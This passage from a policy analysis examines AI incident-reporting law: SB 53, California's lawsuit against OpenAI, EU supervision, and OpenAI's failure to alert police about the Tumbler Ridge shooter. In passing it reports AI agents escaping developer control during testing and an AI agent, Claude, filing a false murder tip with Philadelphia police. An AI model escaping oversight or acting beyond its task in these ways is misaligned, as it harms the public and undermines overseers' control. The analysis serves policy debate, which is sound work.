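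Arnold and Llerena criticize the law for requiring a developer to report an incident only if it shows deception or greater catastrophic risk, because a government often needs the report to find out whether the incident shows either. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, and give an agency the power to ask follow-up questions. Companies might then test less thoroughly to avoid finding anything they had to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum testing requirements and reports that combine incidents without naming companies, though a province trying to trace a local danger would learn little from the combined reports.

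In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in.

### California's lawsuit

States acted without waiting for the law to change. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In August, Alabama issued a subpoena and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

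On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without adequate safeguards, misled the public about the risks, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community.

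In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations. It said every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

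If the state's account is accurate, a developer may not cooperate even with the state where it is based. OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, and Bonta already had unusual influence over the company because his office oversees charitable assets in California. In October 2025, after investigating and negotiating for a year and a half over OpenAI's plan to restructure, he obtained commitments from the company to prioritise safety and stay in the state, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). British Columbia had no comparable influence over OpenAI.

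The state wants the court to stop the alleged practices, make OpenAI repay money that people and organisations lost, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000, although the state may count violations differently. Discovery could be far more useful to the state than the penalties, because a judge could order OpenAI to hand over the incident records.

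### Federal limits on state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 against what it called "50 discordant" state standards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order also directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over such laws.

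A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Pre-empting one requires a valid federal statute or regulation. Without a new one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. It is not known to have sued over SB 53. The order also did not stop New York from completing its law or Illinois from passing one.

That December, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block another California disclosure law, which requires developers to describe their training data. xAI called the requirement a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The same argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies black out trade secrets in published documents and keeps incident reports confidential.

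Congress could override the state laws but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. By early December 2026, members had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would depend less on what companies chose to report.

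SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A company that follows the designated rule satisfies California's reporting requirements. The federal rule does not have to make companies send their reports to California, so the state could give up its own copies by designating it.

### The European Union's single supervisor

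The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office carries out the enforcement, and these powers took effect in August 2026. Berlin's commissioner could use privacy law against DeepSeek's app, but neither she nor any German state supervises the underlying model under the AI Act.

The AI Office has broader powers than California's emergency office. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must report serious incidents. An incident or malfunction that leads to a single death can count, but a threat that has not yet led to harm normally would not. The office can demand documents, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most developers outside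 the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so officials have someone local to deal with.

Lower authorities can still get information when these powers are centralised. A national authority investigating a high-risk AI system can ask the AI Office to enforce access if it cannot get information about the model behind the system. The office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. American states have no such right to request what a developer has told the federal government.

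The EU can also share confidential information with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena cite this as a way for the United States to learn from the AI Office. Canada could negotiate such an agreement, but it is less clear whether a province's regulator could receive information directly under one.

### One recipient or many

Arnold and Llerena favour giving the federal government the central role when a report concerns national security or loss of control. They argue that states often lack the expertise to judge a report on an unreleased model, and that a report does little good if it stays in a state agency with little authority. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, also prefers federal regulation. A single recipient could hire specialists more easily than 50 states could, and companies would not have to work out three deadlines during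 an emergency. Fewer copies of a report would also mean fewer chances for someone to steal details of a security weakness.

But a single recipient may miss a report's significance, or decide not to act on it for political reasons. The Trump administration spent much of the year after its executive order opposing the kind of state regulation that would require these reports. In Illinois, the attorney general will get a copy and can act even if the emergency agency does not. A state's police and hospitals might also have to respond to a local danger.

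Companies could satisfy several governments by submitting one form to a shared system, which would send copies to the federal government and to every state with a clear need for one. As Arnold and Llerena point out, most of the cost of a report comes from producing the information, so an extra recipient adds little. Confidentiality would be harder to protect, but a state could receive only the parts relevant to its residents, without technical details that would help an attacker.

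A foreign province would gain most from a law that required companies to notify the place where harm is likely. If companies reported to a single American agency instead, that agency could deal with Ottawa through existing channels. But unless the law required the agency to share reports, British Columbia would depend on two national governments, rather than the company, to pass on the information.

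## June 2025 to February 2026: what OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter and what British Columbia was told

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northeastern British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over messages about gun violence, without telling the police. After the attack it contacted the police but did not tell the provincial government, which learned about the account from the press. No Canadian statute appears to have required OpenAI to report the account at either point, although privacy law probably allowed it to warn the police.

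### The decision in June 2025

The user described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that the staff who reviewed the flagged account had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police.

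The *Journal* reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting Canadian police. *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* (Christian, 2026) reports that some urged their leaders to do it. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff had considered a referral and decided against it.

Who at OpenAI decided not to notify police is in dispute. In September 2026, people who had been at the school filed 30 lawsuits, which Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning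 the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it. British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges that leaders rejected a recommendation to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the parts of his statement that Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral, so that allegation is more plausible than the one about Lehane. No court has ruled on either allegation.

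### Why the account fell short of the threshold

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the account had not met this threshold.

"Credible" and "imminent" are separate tests. On an ordinary reading, a threat is credible if the user seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if they might do so soon. Someone who seriously intends to attack a school but has not chosen a date passes the first test and fails the second. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI's reviewers could have been right in June that nothing was imminent and still have failed to report a dangerous person. Even if true, the plaintiffs' allegation would not prove that anyone broke the company's rule, because investigators could have found the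 threat credible while their leaders found that it was not imminent.

O'Leary's letter suggests that OpenAI's criteria for referring accounts were themselves at fault. She wrote that the company had since made them "more flexible", because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She said the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. The old criteria therefore probably relied heavily on those three details.

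O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the new criteria to "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. Brooke (2026) points out in *Federal AI minister disappointed with OpenAI* that the letter does not make clear when the new protocol took effect. If it took effect in late 2025, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned and might have called the police before February. O'Leary does not mention any review of those accounts.

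There is a good case for a high threshold for reporting users to police. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 accounts like this one in a year, and one of the users will go on to attack somebody. If the company refers them all, police will question 999 harmless people, and some of those visits will go badly. Other users, including some the chatbot might have persuaded to get help, may stop telling it about violent thoughts. But OpenAI was already choosing a small number of accounts for human review, and a company could refer the few that most worried its investigators without reporting everyone who mentioned a gun.

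Outsiders cannot tell whether this account belonged in that small group without reading the conversations. *Mother Jones* described some of them in September, including one about a shooting in a classroom, but did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Outsiders would also need to know which conversations took place before the ban, because OpenAI could not have judged in June what the user typed later.

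The ban was the only protective step OpenAI took in June, and the shooter got around it by opening a second account and continuing to use ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it didn't detect her. O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

### What police could have done with a warning

The RCMP is a federal force, but it also serves as British Columbia's provincial police under contract and patrols Tumbler Ridge, so it was the obvious agency to warn. Northern Health, the regional health authority, might have helped if the user was already a patient, and the school district might have helped if the messages pointed to a school. But neither could have searched a house or taken away a gun, and OpenAI would not have known whether the user was a patient or a student.

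Mother Jones (2026) reported that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the shooter. OpenAI judged the account from the messages alone, but police could have compared the messages with their own records. Ambiguous messages may look much worse to an officer who knows the household.

An officer does not need a warrant to knock on a door and ask to talk. Beyond that, each power has its own legal test:

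- Under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, police may take a person to a doctor if she is acting in a way likely to endanger herself or others and appears to have a mental disorder. They may rely on information from someone else, but old chat messages would probably not be enough by themselves.
- Under the Criminal Code, a judge may issue a warrant to seize weapons if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person has one and that it is unsafe to leave it with her. Police can do this without charging her with a crime.
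- A judge may impose a peace bond, an order to keep the peace for up to a year, if someone reasonably fears that the person will injure them. The conditions can include a ban on having weapons.
- Under *Brecknell*, police could have applied for a production order for the full conversations.

A criminal charge would have been difficult. The offence of uttering threats requires that the person meant the words to intimidate somebody or be taken seriously, and someone who describes a violent scene to a chatbot may assume nobody will read it.

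If OpenAI had reported its suspicions, police might have seized weapons or arranged treatment, or they might have had one conversation and closed the file. Either response is plausible because police already knew of the shooter, which would have made the warning more alarming but had not led them to prevent the attack. Premier David Eby was therefore too confident when he said on 26 February, according to Brooke, that the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had made a report. Eby acknowledged the same day that there had been other chances, and asked where they would have been "if the shooter had never logged into OpenAI". MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that the company later made a related point in court, arguing that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials concerned are in British Columbia.

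### What the law required and allowed before the attack

Canadian law imposes no general duty to report that someone may commit a crime, only narrower duties. Since 2011, a federal statute has required internet services to report child sexual abuse images, but Parliament has passed no equivalent for threats of violence. In CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* (2026), Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, compared AI companies with teachers and doctors, who must report suspected harm to a minor. In British Columbia that duty applies to everyone, but it mainly concerns children whom a parent has harmed or failed to protect, so it does not fit a user who may attack strangers. One question in the California lawsuits is whether negligence law required a warning.

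The federal and British Columbian private-sector privacy acts both contain exceptions that let a company disclose personal information without consent, so privacy law was less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest.

The federal act lets a company go to the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. The company may also inform anyone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. British Columbia's act allows disclosure when there are reasonable grounds to believe "compelling circumstances" affect someone's health or safety.

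None of these exceptions uses the word "imminent". "About to commit" and "emergency" suggest urgency, but "compelling circumstances" could plausibly cover a serious danger with no specific date. OpenAI could therefore have set a lower threshold in British Columbia than the one it used, at least under the provincial act.

The emergency exceptions require the company to notify the person in writing that it has disclosed the information, and it may not want to tell a possible attacker that it has called the police. The federal exception for reporting a crime does not require this notice, but it fits an explicit plan better than a violent scenario that might be fiction.

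After the shooting, federal privacy commissioner Philippe Dufresne said Canada could protect people from imminent harm while respecting privacy, with "appropriate thresholds", Global News reported. Eby still wanted Ottawa to write a reporting rule that would protect companies "in terms of any privacy concerns", according to iNFOnews.ca. If the law only permits disclosure, a company must judge each case itself and defend that judgment if the user complains. A clear duty to disclose would let it point to the statute instead.

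American law may have been a greater obstacle. The Stored Communications Act limits the disclosure of message content, and if it covers chatbots, those limits extend to descriptions of what a user wrote. OpenAI could then have given the RCMP the shooter's name, but could have explained its concern only through the FBI in an emergency. But O'Leary does not mention the act in the letter and gives the threshold as the reason OpenAI stayed silent.

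### 10 to 12 February 2026

OpenAI happened to have two meetings with the British Columbia government that week. Eby gave reporters the dates on 23 February, CFJC Today reported. On 10 February at about 1:30 p.m., Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for AI, met the company to discuss regulation. Police announced an active shooter shortly afterwards. OpenAI could not yet have connected the attack with an old account, so its silence at this meeting is not evidence that it concealed anything.

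Police named the shooter on 11 February, and a couple of hours later Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met OpenAI representatives. The two sides had arranged the meeting weeks earlier to discuss a possible Canadian office, according to the province's background statement in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). Eby said the company revealed nothing at either meeting to suggest it had concerning information.

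The people at the meeting may not have been hiding anything. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found the second account after the shooter's name became public, but did not say how many hours later. Staff in San Francisco may not have searched for the name by the time the meeting began, or may have found the account without telling colleagues in British Columbia. OpenAI has internal messages from that afternoon that would show which happened.

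By 12 February, somebody at OpenAI almost certainly knew that the company had information about the shooter. OpenAI asked Sali how to contact the RCMP, and her office sent a request to the province's director of policing, who put the company in touch with the police. The province maintains that OpenAI "did not inform any member of government that they had potential evidence". If that is right, the government helped OpenAI reach the police without knowing what information it had to give them.

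OpenAI asked a premier's aide for an RCMP contact two days after the mass shooting, so it probably had no working channel to the force, though it may have wanted a particular investigator. Even if OpenAI's leaders had decided to report the account in June 2025, staff might have had to start by working out whom to call.

The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted police after the attack but gave no date, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it had supplied information on the individual and her use of ChatGPT, which may or may not have included the messages themselves.

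### How the province found out

The *Journal* published its story on Friday 20 February, eight days after OpenAI asked for the police contact. OpenAI confirmed the ban the same day. In a provincial government statement on 21 February, Eby called the reports "profoundly disturbing". He referred to "reports that allege" OpenAI had intelligence before the attack, which suggests that his government was relying on the press. The RCMP had known for several days, but police do not normally share evidence with politicians during an investigation.

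OpenAI's silence towards the province was much less serious than its silence in June, because the attack had already happened and the company had told the body responsible for investigating it. But if the province had known during those eight days, it could have prepared the victims' families for the news instead of leaving them to read it. It could also have asked whether OpenAI had closed other accounts in British Columbia over violent messages without telling the police. That question was urgent for public safety, and a murder investigation might not have covered it. The province would also have known, while discussing regulation and a new office with OpenAI, that the company's rule on calling the police might have failed.

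No law required OpenAI to tell the premier's office. A company may not destroy evidence or mislead investigators, but it generally commits no offence by failing to volunteer information. Privacy law also gave OpenAI a reason not to share the details, since the federal act protects personal information for 20 years after a person's death. The act's exception for reporting crimes covers disclosure to the RCMP much more clearly than disclosure to a premier's aide. OpenAI could have avoided most of the privacy problem by telling Sali on 12 February that it had evidence for the investigators, without describing any messages.

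The police were the first to turn to legal compulsion. Eby announced on 21 February that they were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by AI companies and social media platforms. Under the Criminal Code, a preservation order stops a company from deleting specified data for up to 90 days but does not require it to hand the data over. To get the data, police need a production order or a treaty request, and either would give the records to the police, not the provincial government.

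## February to September 2026: promises, negotiated agreements and proposals for a duty to report

Police could ask a judge for OpenAI's records, but the premier's office could not, so for several months the provincial government relied mainly on talks. OpenAI made promises to federal ministers and to Premier Eby, mostly about how it would handle dangerous users in future. None of the promises was legally binding, and by July the province had hired lawyers.

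### What OpenAI promised Ottawa

Solomon and three other federal ministers met OpenAI representatives on 24 February. Two days later, O’Leary wrote to Solomon that the company would:

- keep strengthening its criteria for referring users to police, with help from the Canadian government and experts, and work on transparency about its referrals
- set up direct points of contact with Canadian police
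- have ChatGPT direct distressed users to help in their own area
- get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

O'Leary sent copies to the three other ministers but to nobody in British Columbia's government. She offered to "engage with federal and provincial governments" in the months ahead, which committed OpenAI to talking with them but not to handing over information.

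British Columbia could not enforce any of this. The letter was not a contract, since neither government had given OpenAI anything in return, and O'Leary set no deadlines. The province might have had a slightly stronger position from April, when OpenAI said publicly that it notifies police of imminent and credible risks. If that were untrue, a consumer regulator could argue that the company had misled its customers, but the regulator would need OpenAI's referral records to prove it.

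Solomon obtained further promises from Altman in a video call on 4 March. In a statement reported by CKOM, Solomon said OpenAI would review accounts it had already flagged and report to the RCMP any that met its new criteria. This was the most useful promise, because the review could identify other dangerous users in British Columbia whom the company had banned without telling anyone. However, BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson described the call without specifically confirming this promise. Solomon said Altman also agreed to provide a report on OpenAI's new systems for identifying high-risk users, which the minister would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine.

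There is little public evidence of how well OpenAI kept these promises. In February it did not answer Global News' questions about when it had changed its referral rules. In late May, Giansante wrote in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that the company had not yet provided its plan for meeting its commitments.

OpenAI published its first referral figure on 30 October, reporting more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not compare the total with earlier quarters or break it down by country, so the figure does not show Canada's share. The company promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but did not commit to including referrals by country.

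OpenAI said its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to a news story about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. According to the story, he spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter it was reporting on. The company had passed the information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. With a direct contact at the RCMP, OpenAI could report a Canadian emergency without going through the FBI.

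### The premier, the apology and the mediation

Eby had his own call with Altman on 5 March, joined by O'Leary and the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, Darryl Krakowka. CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier* reports that Altman would apologise to the town and that the company would help develop a federal rule requiring AI companies to report threats. OpenAI confirmed both commitments.

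Eby acknowledged that Altman had not been obliged to take the call, and said a review by his staff suggested that OpenAI had better reporting standards than similar companies operating in Canada. He still thought the standards inadequate, because a company that was free not to report could again choose not to.

Altman's apology took seven weeks and came in a letter that Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) published on 24 April. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account, and explained that he, Eby and Krakowka had agreed to give the community time to grieve. Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to Daily Hive's *B.C. premier calls OpenAI CEO's Tumbler Ridge apology 'grossly insufficient'* (2026). Altman went further than O'Leary, who had explained but not apologised for the decision not to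 alert police, but he added no facts about who made that decision or why.

On 3 September, the day after witnesses to the shooting filed 30 lawsuits, Eby blamed OpenAI for them. He said the company had walked away from mediation, and he called its decision inexcusable and disgraceful. OpenAI did not immediately respond, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Kwon had written that week that the company would "continue to engage in good faith", but he was discussing the lawsuits in general. The public therefore has only Eby's account of how the mediation ended. Mediation is normally confidential and either side may leave, so OpenAI could have had a reason it could not disclose, such as a disagreement over money.

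A successful mediation might also have kept the facts hidden. The new plaintiffs wanted damages, the shooter's messages and OpenAI's internal documents about its decision, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Companies often settle lawsuits partly to keep such documents private. The families could reasonably have accepted a confidential settlement to avoid years in court, but the province would have learned nothing from it.

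British Columbia Attorney General Niki Sharma complained in a government statement on 2 September that Altman's and O'Leary's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected. She was talking about help for the victims, so her complaint doesn't show that OpenAI had broken its promises to set up an RCMP contact or change its referral criteria.

### What California and Delaware obtained

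California and Delaware had negotiated firmer terms with OpenAI the previous October. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the company wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and investors could hold ordinary shares in it. California had a say because its attorney general oversees charitable assets, and Delaware had one because OpenAI was incorporated there.

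Either state could have sued to try to stop the restructuring. A long delay could have lost OpenAI billions of dollars, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut its planned investment if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. The attorneys general also used their review to ask OpenAI for information about its safety precautions. They wrote to the company in September 2025, after reports linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide in California and a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

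Under the terms they announced in October, the nonprofit continues to appoint the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can require extra safeguards or stop a model's release. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and receive the information its directors get. Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

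Under these terms, safety information goes mostly to a committee inside OpenAI. The main published terms do not require the company to tell either state about a dangerous user, an escaped agent or a failed test. When California sought information about OpenAI's escaped agents in 2026, its attorney general had to issue a subpoena.

The undertakings are still stronger than O'Leary's letter, because the two states can sue if OpenAI misuses charitable assets. The states obtained the undertakings when OpenAI needed something from them. British Columbia has no authority over an American charity, and the most it could offer OpenAI in February was help with a possible Canadian office.

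### British Columbia's abandoned bill

British Columbia had dropped a threat of its own two years earlier. In March 2024 Sharma introduced Bill 12, the Public Health Accountability and Cost Recovery Act. It would have let the province sue companies, including social media platforms, for the public cost of treating people their products had harmed.

The bill resembled British Columbia's earlier tobacco law, which lets the government claim the cost of treating a whole population and prove its case with statistics instead of individual patients' records. Tobacco companies had objected that the law covered conduct outside the province, but the Supreme Court of Canada rejected that argument in 2005 because the law concerned the cost of disease in British Columbia.

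Business groups complained that Bill 12 was broad enough to cover almost any product. On 23 April 2024, Eby paused the bill after Meta, TikTok, Snap and X agreed to join an "online safety action table", a forum for discussing how to protect young people. Meta also agreed to help spread official information during natural disasters. The bill lapsed when the legislature dissolved for that autumn's election.

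The threat of the bill brought four foreign companies into talks within six weeks. But the province then dropped the bill in exchange for those talks, without requiring the companies to disclose anything. OpenAI was not one of the four, and a forum about children on social media would probably not have discussed when a chatbot company should call the police.

Bill 12 would not have made OpenAI report the shooter either. If it had passed and covered her case, the province could have sued in its own courts, where OpenAI would have had to produce relevant documents. A judgment for health costs would also have been easier to enforce in California than a fine. The lawsuit might have taken a very long time, though. Canada's tobacco litigation lasted more than 20 years before a settlement in 2025. When the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced in July that it had hired lawyers in Vancouver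 and California, it cited its cases against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies as precedents.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's handling of the false murder tip is a fairer test of voluntary notice than Tumbler Ridge, because Anthropic did tell the authorities. The company discovered in late September what Claude had done in July. It told the Philadelphia police a week or two later, two days before publishing its findings. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

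A wait of a week or two was tolerable for a tip already marked as spam, but would be far too long for a threat to someone's life. Most of the total delay came earlier, before Anthropic examined its records of Claude's actions. A city that wanted faster notice would therefore need a developer to promise both to report incidents quickly and to check within a fixed time what its agents had done on public websites.

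Philadelphia heard from Anthropic before the public did, whereas British Columbia's government learned about the shooter's account from the press. But Anthropic had much less to lose than OpenAI. Its mistake was embarrassing but apparently hurt nobody, while OpenAI's information about the shooter could be used against it in lawsuits over eight deaths. Companies are likely to be least reliable about voluntarily disclosing the information that would damage them most, which is often what a government most needs.

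### Proposals for a duty to report

Eby wanted Parliament to make reporting compulsory for every AI company. In March, Solomon said the federal government was considering stronger privacy rules, protections against online harm and transparency requirements for AI, but he did not commit to Eby's proposal. Ottawa's previous proposed Online Harms Act had never become law. The plaintiffs who sued in California in September also sought mandatory reporting as one of the remedies.

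The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George instead urged the federal and provincial governments to ban children under 16 from using AI tools. Such a ban would not have applied to the shooter, who was 18 at the time of the attack and at least 17 when OpenAI closed her account.

No clear legal framework required AI companies to report threats when Giansante wrote in May, and neither Parliament nor British Columbia's legislature is known to have enacted one since. In late September, Ottawa was still responding to press reports, saying that the newly published account of the shooter's conversations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

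British Columbia could pass its own reporting law without waiting for Parliament. A 2010 provincial law requires hospitals to tell police when they treat someone for a gunshot or stab wound, giving the patient's name and location but not the medical file. A similar law could require an AI company to give police a user's name, contact details and a short warning. Police would then have to get a production order for the messages. Leaving the messages out of the company's report would reduce the conflict with the American Stored Communications Act.

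A company might argue that such a law was really criminal law, which only Parliament can pass. The province would answer that it was protecting its residents rather than punishing crime, and the hospital law makes that answer plausible. But the province would still have trouble collecting a fine in California. A federal duty would cover the whole country and avoid the constitutional argument, though Ottawa would have much the same trouble collecting fines abroad.

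The European Union has had a comparable duty since 2024. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, an online service that stores users' content must promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely crimes, even if they are not imminent. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as this kind of service.

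### The case for a duty

Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspicious transactions, and with health professionals, who she says must report patients who pose a serious threat. The bank comparison is better, because Canadian law often allows but does not require doctors to warn the police about a dangerous patient. OpenAI was in much the same position in June 2025.

Conflict of interest is a stronger argument. A company that reports a user risks bad publicity and a privacy complaint, while one that stays silent usually faces no consequences, because most people who type violent messages never attack anyone. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining AI companies' safety systems are those who profit from them. Kwon called his staff's judgment "not infallible" but defended it as based on balancing privacy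 and safety. His staff may well be conscientious, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

A duty to report would also hold competing companies to the same rules. Under voluntary rules, a company that reports more users may lose customers to one that promises never to call the police. If Eby's staff were right that OpenAI had the best standards in Canada, its competitors may be missing threats that OpenAI would now report.

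### Objections and replies

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy. He argued that people would not want Google to monitor their e-mail and report on it, and he saw little difference between that and doing the same with chatbot conversations. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, replied that chatbots, unlike e-mail, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. That difference is a good reason to regulate what a chatbot tells a violent user, but it does not make the user's own words less private.

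A narrower duty would better address Geist's concern about surveillance. OpenAI already scans conversations, and its staff read some of them, so a law could apply only to threats that staff had already reviewed, without requiring new monitoring. Canada's law on reporting child sexual abuse images also does not require companies to search for them. But a company could avoid the duty by reviewing less. Lawmakers could require large developers to keep a review system of a certain standard, but that would mandate some of the surveillance that worries Geist.

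False alarms can do serious harm. The Brazilian farmer denies guilt, and he left custody with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed and not ChatGPT's replies, which might change how his words read. If he is innocent, OpenAI's warning helped keep him in custody wrongly for 54 days, though it may have saved his son if he is guilty. A law could reduce the risk to innocent people by requiring police to obtain the full conversation before charging anyone. It could also penalise companies only for ignoring their own reviewers' findings, because companies that feared penalties for reasonable mistakes would report almost everything to protect themselves.

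People with mental illness would bear much of the burden, since they may tell a chatbot about violent thoughts they have no intention of acting on. Police visits to people in distress are sometimes fatal. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. Some British Columbia cities have crisis teams that send a mental-health worker and a trained peer instead of police. These teams would be a better first response to many reports, but a small northern town may not have one, and a team should not go unprotected to a house where someone has a gun.

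A duty to report could even make violence more likely if it stopped people from talking about their violent thoughts. The economist Griffin Edwards found in 2014 that American state laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5%. He suggested that patients may hide their intentions and therapists may avoid dangerous patients. The finding is a reason for caution, but homicide rates change for many reasons, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a therapist. OpenAI already tells users that it may call the police, so a legal duty would change their expectations less than the warning laws changed those of therapists' patients.

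The workload for police depends mainly on the threshold for reporting. If a tenth of OpenAI's 200 referrals had gone to Canada, police there would have received about 20 in three months. Ten times as many would still be only about two a day across the country. A badly drafted duty could produce far more. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. However, software can recognise many known images automatically, but a person has to judge whether a threat is real.

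Canada has a model for handling large numbers of uncertain reports. Banks report suspicious transactions to a federal agency, FINTRAC, which analyses the reports and gives police only the information that meets a legal test. A similar office for AI threats could employ mental-health specialists, compare warnings from several companies and spare small police detachments from sorting through them. It would need to work around the clock so that urgent reports did not wait over a weekend.

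On balance, the objections support a narrow duty to report rather than no duty. The law should cover people whom trained reviewers consider a credible threat of serious violence, even if the reviewers do not know when an attack might happen. Whether it would have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter depends on what OpenAI's investigators concluded in June 2025, which the company and the plaintiffs dispute.

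### Terms worth negotiating

Until a legislature acts, a province can try to obtain similar terms by agreement. An agreement is worth having if it specifies who receives the information, what triggers a report, how soon the company must send it, who checks that the company complies, and what happens if it doesn't.

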